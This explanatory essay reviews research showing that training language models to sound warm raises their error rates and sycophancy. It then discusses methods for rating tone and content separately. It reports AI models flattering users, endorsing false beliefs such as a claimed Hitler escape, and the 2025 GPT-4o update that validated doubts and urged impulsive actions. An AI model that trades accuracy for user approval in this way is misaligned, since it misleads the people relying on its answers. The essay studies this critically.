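A company that wants a friendlier chatbot aims to change its tone without changing its content. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this is possible by retraining five language models to sound warmer and counting their mistakes before and after. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap widened when users said they were sad or stated a false belief.

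### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, which contained 3,667 ChatGPT replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, which means adjusting the models to make them more likely to produce similar text. The models were GPT-4o and four openly available ones, Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, all from 2024.

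The researchers define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. To measure it, they used GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how likely each answer was after friendly openings such as "My friend said" and after distant ones such as "The stranger said". An answer scores higher the better it fits the friendly openings compared with the distant ones. The scores rose during training, and human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

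The human check was necessary because the automatic score can mislead. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used the score to pick the more empathetic of two answers. Its choices matched people's only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Empathy isn't the same as warmth, but the two overlap a good deal.

Each model answered 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions reworded as a user might type them, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote free-text answers, which GPT-4o marked right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sample of its marks with human judgements.

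### How many more errors they made

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The table gives the additional errors of the warm models, compared with the original models on the same questions:

| Questions | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All tasks, nothing added | 7.4 |
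| All tasks, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All tasks, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All tasks, false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| All tasks, user expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |

These are percentage points, not percentages. In relative terms, the average increase in errors across the four tasks was 60%.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is well above the averages for plain questions and presumably describes particular models and conditions. In a summary for the public, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate". This is a different quantity, because a model that drops from 80% to 50% correct loses 30 percentage points but 37.5% of its accuracy.

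Some of the errors look like a friendly manner taken too far. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model's reply included an invitation to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and falsely claimed that declassified documents supported the escape. The friendly opening would have been harmless if a correction had followed.

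### Whether warmth was responsible

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

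For a more direct comparison, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the conversations and the training procedure did not by themselves cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The comparison is less clean for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate (the setting that controls how much each example changes a model), which may have reduced the harm to accuracy. The other two models used the same settings for both styles.

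Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less and less consistently than after warmth training. The largest drops were 14 percentage points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both on questions that included false beliefs.

GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making the replies friendlier, and this possible cause is harder to exclude. If so, the models learned from examples that had lost substance as well as changed tone. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with their originals, and even if all 50 had passed, up to about 6% of the rest could have been faulty. Earlier comparisons of source texts and edited versions found that AI edits can change meaning despite instructions to preserve it.

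Shi and colleagues point to another gap, which is that nobody had trained a model on the same kind of conversations with the replies left unedited. They did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests:

| Model and test | Before training | Unedited replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
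| Llama, general knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, general knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on unedited replies lowered every score, and training on warm replies did no worse overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the lower scores is a mismatch between casual conversations and the tests, not warmth.

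That is a serious objection for small models, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. The unedited replies came from an older version of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had reworked the warm ones, so a model that imitates the unedited replies may learn weaker answers. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, which give a model little opportunity to go along with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues found the losses in free-text answers and almost none on standard tests. Their cold models, some much larger than any Shi and colleagues used, mostly kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations.

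Training for warmth therefore probably reduces accuracy more than fine-tuning in general does, but 7.4 percentage points may overstate the effect of warmth. An experiment with unedited, warm and cold replies, all by the same writer, would give a better estimate.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The warm models learned from rewritten examples, not from ratings, so their loss of accuracy doesn't show that raters reward inaccuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment shows that tone and accuracy are linked inside models. They suggest that human raters may have taught models to favour warmth over correctness at an earlier stage of training, but they didn't test this. Evidence about ratings has to come from studies of models trained on ratings. Hosking and colleagues, for example, tentatively found that human feedback had made Llama 2 more assertive.

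The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual name for a model telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI trains its models partly on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

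A small calculation shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − t) × main signal + t × thumbs signal

where t is the weight on the thumbs data. With invented scores, a reply that corrects the user gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. At t = 0.1, the correction wins by 0.76 to 0.63. At t = 0.4, flattery wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The order switches at about t = 0.29, although nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

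OpenAI similarly believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. It gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

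Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The expert testers had a different standard, but the trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. That made the trial a poor safeguard against this fault, because if users reward flattery, the same preference that led a model to flatter them will also improve its results in the trial.

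OpenAI changed the model's instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and to try some updates with volunteers first. It also said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The announced changes did not include removing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training.

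### How people rate agreeable answers

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people rated the endorsing chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality. They also became 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

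Another of their experiments separated agreement from tone. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised the quality rating by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97), while style had no significant effect. With an interval that wide, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of style.

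This makes tone harder to separate from substance, because whether a reply takes the user's side is part of its substance. Participants responded to what the replies said but gave higher ratings to the position that suited them. The experiment had no neutral reply, so they may have marked down criticism more than they rewarded praise.

A warm style can also make agreement seem less authentic. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides. When the chatbot complimented people, they found it less authentic if it also adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7, against 4.03). When its tone was neutral, adopting their opinion made it seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). The interaction was statistically significant but small. A neutral chatbot that adopts people's opinions may therefore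 be more persuasive than one that also compliments them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, varied how warm a chatbot sounded and how closely it tied its replies to the user's situation. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

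Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the plain one. The discussions concerned opinions, not the questions used to measure accuracy, so nobody knowingly preferred a wrong answer. People may also have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its independence, since the instructions changed both.

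In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good across versions, without being given information about which version had helped.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected if all three were equally popular. When asked why, they were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

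### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

The simplest method is to tell a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm everywhere lowered GPT-4o mini's general-knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Of the eight instructions they tried, the one to be warm about emotions and direct about facts produced the best general-knowledge score. But that instruction also warned against unnecessary warmth, which the model sometimes applied too broadly, making its replies to people seeking emotional support worse.

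Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. After this training, Llama's scores on misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine did not change, and its score for counselling replies rose from 3.47 to 3.61. Warm training on casual conversations had raised the counselling score to 4.28. Accuracy may have held partly because the tone changed less. Practice on similar questions probably helped too, but we can't tell how much without a version that had neutral replies.

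The same training also lowered Llama's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 50% to 27%, a drop that the accuracy scores did not reflect. With another version that matched tone to the task (direct for mathematics, firm for false claims and warm for emotional support), the score fell only to 42%. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but more than 90% were still sycophantic.

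Shi and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment closer to training on ratings, rewarding one small model for empathy, along with suitable length and general quality. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and staying honest. They ran the experiment only once, and suggest that future rewards should score empathy and correctness together.

Training aimed directly at sycophancy looks more promising. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in such conversations, with improvements in other subjects too. The replies may also have become less warm, so a fair test would also measure whether users felt understood when the model disagreed with them.

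## Rating methods that score tone and content separately

To find out whether readers reward tone or content, a researcher can write four versions of a message instead of two: plain and complete, plain and incomplete, polished and complete, and polished and incomplete. This factorial design varies tone and completeness independently, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each. For the manager's email, the plain incomplete version would be "The budget figures in your draft don't match the ledger. I need a corrected version." The polished complete version would thank the colleague and still mention noon on Thursday, the auditors and section 4.

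Suppose readers rate the versions from 1 to 7, with these invented averages:

| Wording | Complete | Incomplete | Penalty for missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Polished | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Gain from polish | 1.0 | 1.2 | |

Polish raises the rating by an average of (1.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.1 points, and missing content lowers it by an average of (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2 points. Polish also reduces the penalty for missing content from 0.3 to 0.1 points. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other.

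Studies of AI editing usually compare only the original message with the AI's version. If the AI left something out, they are comparing a plain, complete message with a polished, incomplete one, and the rating rises by 0.9. That rise combines a gain of 1.0 from the polish with a loss of 0.1 from the missing content, and a single comparison can't separate the two effects.

Even with four versions, the averages don't show whether polish makes readers notice fewer omissions or mind them less. Asking readers afterwards what was missing would help settle this.

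The design also needs many readers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each person rates one version, about 280 readers per version give an 80% chance of detecting the average content effect of 0.2. To be equally likely to detect the interaction, also 0.2, a study needs about 1,130 readers per version. A study with 50 readers per version would almost certainly detect the tone effect but probably miss the content effect and the interaction.

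### The Dr. Fox lectures

Education researchers ran factorial experiments of this kind in the 1970s, after a famous hoax. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported that they had hired an actor to lecture university teachers as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on game theory and medical education. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of forty years of research on the lecture, describes the script as a distorted popular-science article full of invented terms and contradictions. The actor delivered it with lively gestures and jokes. One audience heard the lecture live and two others watched it on film, and all three rated it favourably. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that the actor's style had seduced people into thinking they had learned something. But they did not test anyone's knowledge, and they had no duller lecture for comparison.

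Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, added both. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either an expressive or a plain manner. Unrelated examples, short stories and circular discussions replaced the missing points. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-question test. The averages were:

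| Delivery | Teaching points | Rating | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Plain | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Plain | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Plain | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Cutting the content from 26 points to 4 lowered the rating by 14.3 in the plain lectures and by 4.1 in the expressive ones. This interaction between content and expressiveness was statistically significant, and it matches the pattern in the invented email ratings. Comparing only the full plain lecture with the nearly empty expressive one would have shown the rating rising by 5.2.

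Students may have penalised the missing content in the expressive lectures somewhat. With about 35 students per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.1-point drop in ratings runs from roughly −2 to 11, so Ware and Williams's conclusion that these ratings were not sensitive to content is a little too strong.

The test scores are less straightforward than they look. Students learned as much from the expressive lecture with four points as from the plain one with 26, at least by this test. If each question had four options, which is an assumption, a student who learned k points and guessed the rest would score on average

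k + (26 − k) / 4

A score of 9.5 then corresponds to k = 4. Both audiences may have learned four points, which was everything in the expressive lecture but only a fraction of the plain lecture's 26. A test therefore measures what people learned, which depends on delivery as well as content.

Newer experiments support this. In *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements*, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer (2025) found in six samples totaling 1,465 people that expressive teachers received better evaluations and their students learned more. Incentives for good performance raised test scores to the same level, which suggests that expressiveness works partly by getting students to try harder. Part of an expressive lecturer's higher rating is therefore deserved. A warm email might also get a more careful reading than a curt one, although gestures and tone of voice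 have no exact equivalent in writing.

### When separate questions worked

Ware and Williams added up all 18 items to get one rating. *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalysed two of the early experiments and divided the items into five groups, including one for the lecturer's enthusiasm and one for the lecturer's knowledge. When students had an incentive to learn, expressiveness affected only the enthusiasm ratings, while content affected the knowledge ratings and the exam results. Without an incentive, expressiveness had more influence than content on all five ratings and on the exam.

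This is encouraging for separate scoring, provided raters have a reason to pay attention to the content. But in an experiment by Meier and Feldhusen that Strømsø describes, expressiveness raised every separate rating, while content affected only the rating of how well the lecturer explained things. In another, by Perry, Abrami and Leventhal, students had a week to study the topic, and some could earn extra credit. The Dr. Fox effect appeared in only one of four groups, the students who were promised credit but had not studied, so incentives alone evidently don't remove it.

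Asking people directly whether they learned anything can also reveal what a general rating form misses. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students, who again rated it favourably. But when the researchers asked whether they had learned anything, most said no. Strømsø points out that about 30% did report learning something, so a sizeable minority was fooled.

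People may find it easier to recognise that an hour of nonsense taught them nothing than to notice that a sensible lecture left out 22 points. A student new to biochemistry doesn't know how many points a lecture on memory should cover, just as the manager's colleague doesn't know that section 4 came up.

### Adequacy and fluency in translation

Raters of translations can avoid this problem because every translation has a source text. Researchers have long asked them to score adequacy, which is how much of the meaning the translation conveys, separately from fluency, which is how natural and grammatical it sounds. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) used five-point scales for both, with adequacy running from "none" to "all" of the meaning and fluency from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English".

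The two scores correlated so highly that Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected people could not really separate them. The raters also had no guidelines on how much lost meaning distinguished a 3 from a 4, so many made up their own rules or just used the scales to rank the translations. The researchers therefore tried asking people to rank translations directly. Ranking was the official method at WMT, the field's main annual evaluation, from 2008 to 2016. WMT then switched to continuous-scale ratings focused on adequacy.

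A high correlation between the two scales doesn't prove that raters confused them. One translation in the 2007 evaluation began "Can the US their occupation sustained", which is ungrammatical and hard to understand, so it deserved low marks on both. Output from systems that write smoothly but mistranslate is a better test of whether raters can tell the two qualities apart.

Ratings of separate qualities still correlate in later research. In *MMTE* (2024), a study of translated metaphors, human ratings of fluency, fidelity to the source and other qualities correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.65. The correlations seem weaker when people mark errors. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) sorted errors in English-to-Korean translations into accuracy, fluency and style, and found correlations of 0.29 between accuracy and fluency, 0.10 between accuracy and style, and 0.01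 between fluency and style.

The difference is partly due to the Korean study's use of Kendall's correlation, which usually gives lower values than the Pearson correlation used in the metaphor study. If the scores followed bell curves, 0.29 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.44. The texts and languages also differed, so the comparison only suggests that marking errors separates tone from content better than rating scales do.

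### Marking errors one by one

The most influential scheme for marking errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A rater compares each passage with the source, highlights every error, and gives it a category (such as accuracy, fluency or style) and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators do this for ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. Each set came from a machine translation system or a human translator. The penalty for a passage is

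penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

with two exceptions: a minor punctuation error costs 0.1, and a hopelessly garbled passage costs 25 in total.

In the manager's polished email, the scheme might count the missing deadline and the missing instruction about section 4 as major errors, and the missing reason and the added "a few" as minor ones. The penalty would be 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12. A version that kept everything but contained two clumsy phrases would get a penalty of 2, though a reader charmed by the thanks might prefer the polished email.

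Freitag and colleagues found that MQM rankings differed sharply from WMT's official ones. They also collected overall ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, from both crowd workers and professionals, which helps to explain the difference. These are the ranks of the two human translations that moved most:

| Method | German translation | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT ratings | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
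| Crowd workers, overall score | 5th of 10 | 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, overall score | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, marked errors | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

The German text was a paraphrase of an existing translation, with the wording changed as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

The change of raters seems to matter more here than the change of method. Professionals gave each translation the same rank whether they marked errors or chose a single number. Crowd workers who used the same 0–6 scale and could also see the source ranked both translations much lower. So this experiment is good evidence for using experts, but weaker evidence that experts need to score tone and content separately.

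Marking errors showed why the translations differed. Among the machine systems translating into German, Tohoku had the lowest penalty for accuracy (1.40) and eTranslation had the lowest for fluency (0.56). The professionals gave Tohoku the higher overall score, 3.95 to 3.68, but those scores didn't show eTranslation's advantage in fluency. Human translators had higher penalties than the machines for adding material, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that the translators may have added words to make the text flow.

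### Why the total can still mislead

A total penalty combines accuracy and fluency again, so its meaning depends on which systems researchers compare. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) divided MQM errors from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy errors and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of comparisons between two systems, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. Some of these disagreements probably involve tiny differences, but in each case a single score has to rank one system higher even though it is worse on one of the two qualities.

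In practice, the total matched the adequacy ranking for 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking for 76%. One reason is that the systems varied more in adequacy, with an average variance between systems of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency. When two penalties are added, the one that varies more has more influence on the order.

Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. The total score then agreed with fluency for 82% of pairs and with adequacy for only 62%, although its formula had not changed. The same could happen to preference scores for chatbots. If competing models become almost equally accurate, differences in tone will decide more of the votes, even if voters still care about accuracy just as much.

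The weights are also a matter of judgement. Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished between systems. They did not measure how much harm each error did to a reader. For an email, the sender can best judge whether a lost deadline is five times as bad as an awkward phrase or much worse than that.

Error marking also takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs 951 rated passages per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Even professionals often disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives their agreement as 0.584 and 0.412 for the two language pairs, which is still higher than with simpler rating methods.

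*CoPiT* (2026), a study of translation from Mongolian, still used simple five-point scales for adequacy and fluency. Evaluators' agreement on fluency was 0.263 for English, 0.274 for Korean and 0.635 for Russian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The evaluation covered only 12 sentences, but it suggests that asking people about tone separately doesn't make them agree about it.

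### Three scores for a change of style

AI polishing is closest to what computer scientists call text style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, such as making a rude sentence polite. Researchers usually score separately whether the new text has the intended style, preserves the source's content, and is fluent.

An evaluation needs separate scores for content, friendliness and fluency because a system can do well on any two and still be useless. Copying the manager's email unchanged would get full marks for content and fluency but none for friendliness. Replacing it with "Thank you so much, I really appreciate you!" would be friendly and fluent but lose all the content. Adding "please" and "thanks" at random places might preserve the content and sound friendly, but it wouldn't be good English.

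Averaging the three scores hides these failures. With scores from 0 to 1, both the copied email and the empty thanks average 0.67. Some researchers therefore multiply the scores, which gives 0 in both cases. They also have to multiply each text's scores before averaging over texts. Suppose a system copies half of its texts and replaces the other half with empty thanks. Its average scores are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for content and 1 for fluency, and their product is 0.25. Multiplying within each text first gives the system an overall score of 0, which is correct because none of its texts both changed the style and kept the content.

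Scoring style and content separately requires raters to tell them apart, but some wording affects both. In the manager's email, "when you have a moment" makes the request more polite and implies that it isn't urgent. Removing "perhaps" makes a sentence sound more confident and changes its claim. Evaluators can count such phrases under both headings, as the Korean study did with untranslated words, but the two scores will then be correlated even if every rater is careful.

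### Showing raters the source text

To compare an AI-polished message with the sender's original text, researchers need that text and permission from the sender to use it. An editing tool has the original, but researchers studying sent emails often don't. Raters who have the original can find lost content that no recipient could detect.

Raters who can see the source text still have to look for errors. Crowd workers who could see the source ranked good human translations below several machine ones. In Guo, Sohn and colleagues' study of medical summaries, ratings didn't reflect comprehension even when raters had the source text.

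Seeing the source can also distort tone ratings, because a polite email probably seems more polite next to a curt original. It would be safer to collect tone ratings from people who, like the recipient, have seen only the message.

### Checklists of required content

With a checklist, raters check whether the message includes each item, such as the deadline, the reason, and the instruction about section 4, instead of rating how complete it is overall. Someone has to write the list before seeing the edited version, preferably the sender, who knows what matters. Asking about each item separately leaves less room for a general impression of the message to affect the ratings.

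The list can't include additions that nobody expected the AI to make. A yes or no for each item also misses distortions, such as the misplaced "40%" in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article. Raters could instead mark each item as kept, changed or missing, and then list anything in the edited version that has no basis in the source. This takes longer, and raters will sometimes disagree about what counts as changed.

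### Comprehension tests

Of these methods, only comprehension tests measure what the recipient learned. Someone who hasn't seen the edit must write the questions from the source text, such as "When is the corrected version due?", and include "the message doesn't say" as a possible answer. Freitag and colleagues also mention gap-filling, in which readers use a machine translation to fill in words missing from a trusted translation. For the email, readers could complete "I need a corrected version by ___ on ___" after reading the polished version.

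The total score on such a test can hide missing content. In the lecture experiments, the expressive lecture with four points and the plain one with 26 produced the same average score. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately scoring the questions the edited message answers and those it doesn't. The share of questions it answers reflects how much content the edit kept, and readers' scores on those questions show how well they understood what remained.

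People who expect a test may read more carefully than ordinary recipients. Researchers who want realistic ratings should collect them before mentioning a test.

### Different raters for tone and content

Having one group rate tone and another rate content keeps one rating from influencing the other, but requires more raters. Separate questions barely helped Wu and Aji's crowd workers, who answered them all on one form, so it is still unknown whether separate groups would do better.

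Content raters would still read the message's thanks and confident phrasing. Researchers could instead give them a neutral list of its claims and requests. The list would have to be accurate, and an AI system that wrote it might introduce the same kinds of change that the raters are supposed to find.

The lecture experiments suggest another improvement, giving content raters a stake in the result. A researcher could plant a few omissions and pay raters a bonus for each one they find. The share they find would also be a direct estimate of d, the share of losses that raters notice.

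### Experts and AI assistance

Experts made a clear difference in translation, but their expertise helps only if they apply it. Most of the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies missed most of the planted errors. For an ordinary email, the sender has the relevant expertise.

AI systems can help by comparing two texts without tiring. *Error Analysis Prompting* describes how to prompt a language model to list major and minor errors as an MQM rater would. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI's mistaken verdicts misled raters, so an assistant for checking edits should probably show the evidence rather than declare that the meaning is unchanged.

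A writing tool could do this before a message is sent by listing each item from the source text beside the words that now express it. The manager would see blanks next to "by noon on Thursday" and "Leave section 4 as it is". The list would be much shorter than a medical record, and the manager knows exactly what it should contain, but a manager in a hurry could still send the message without reading the list.
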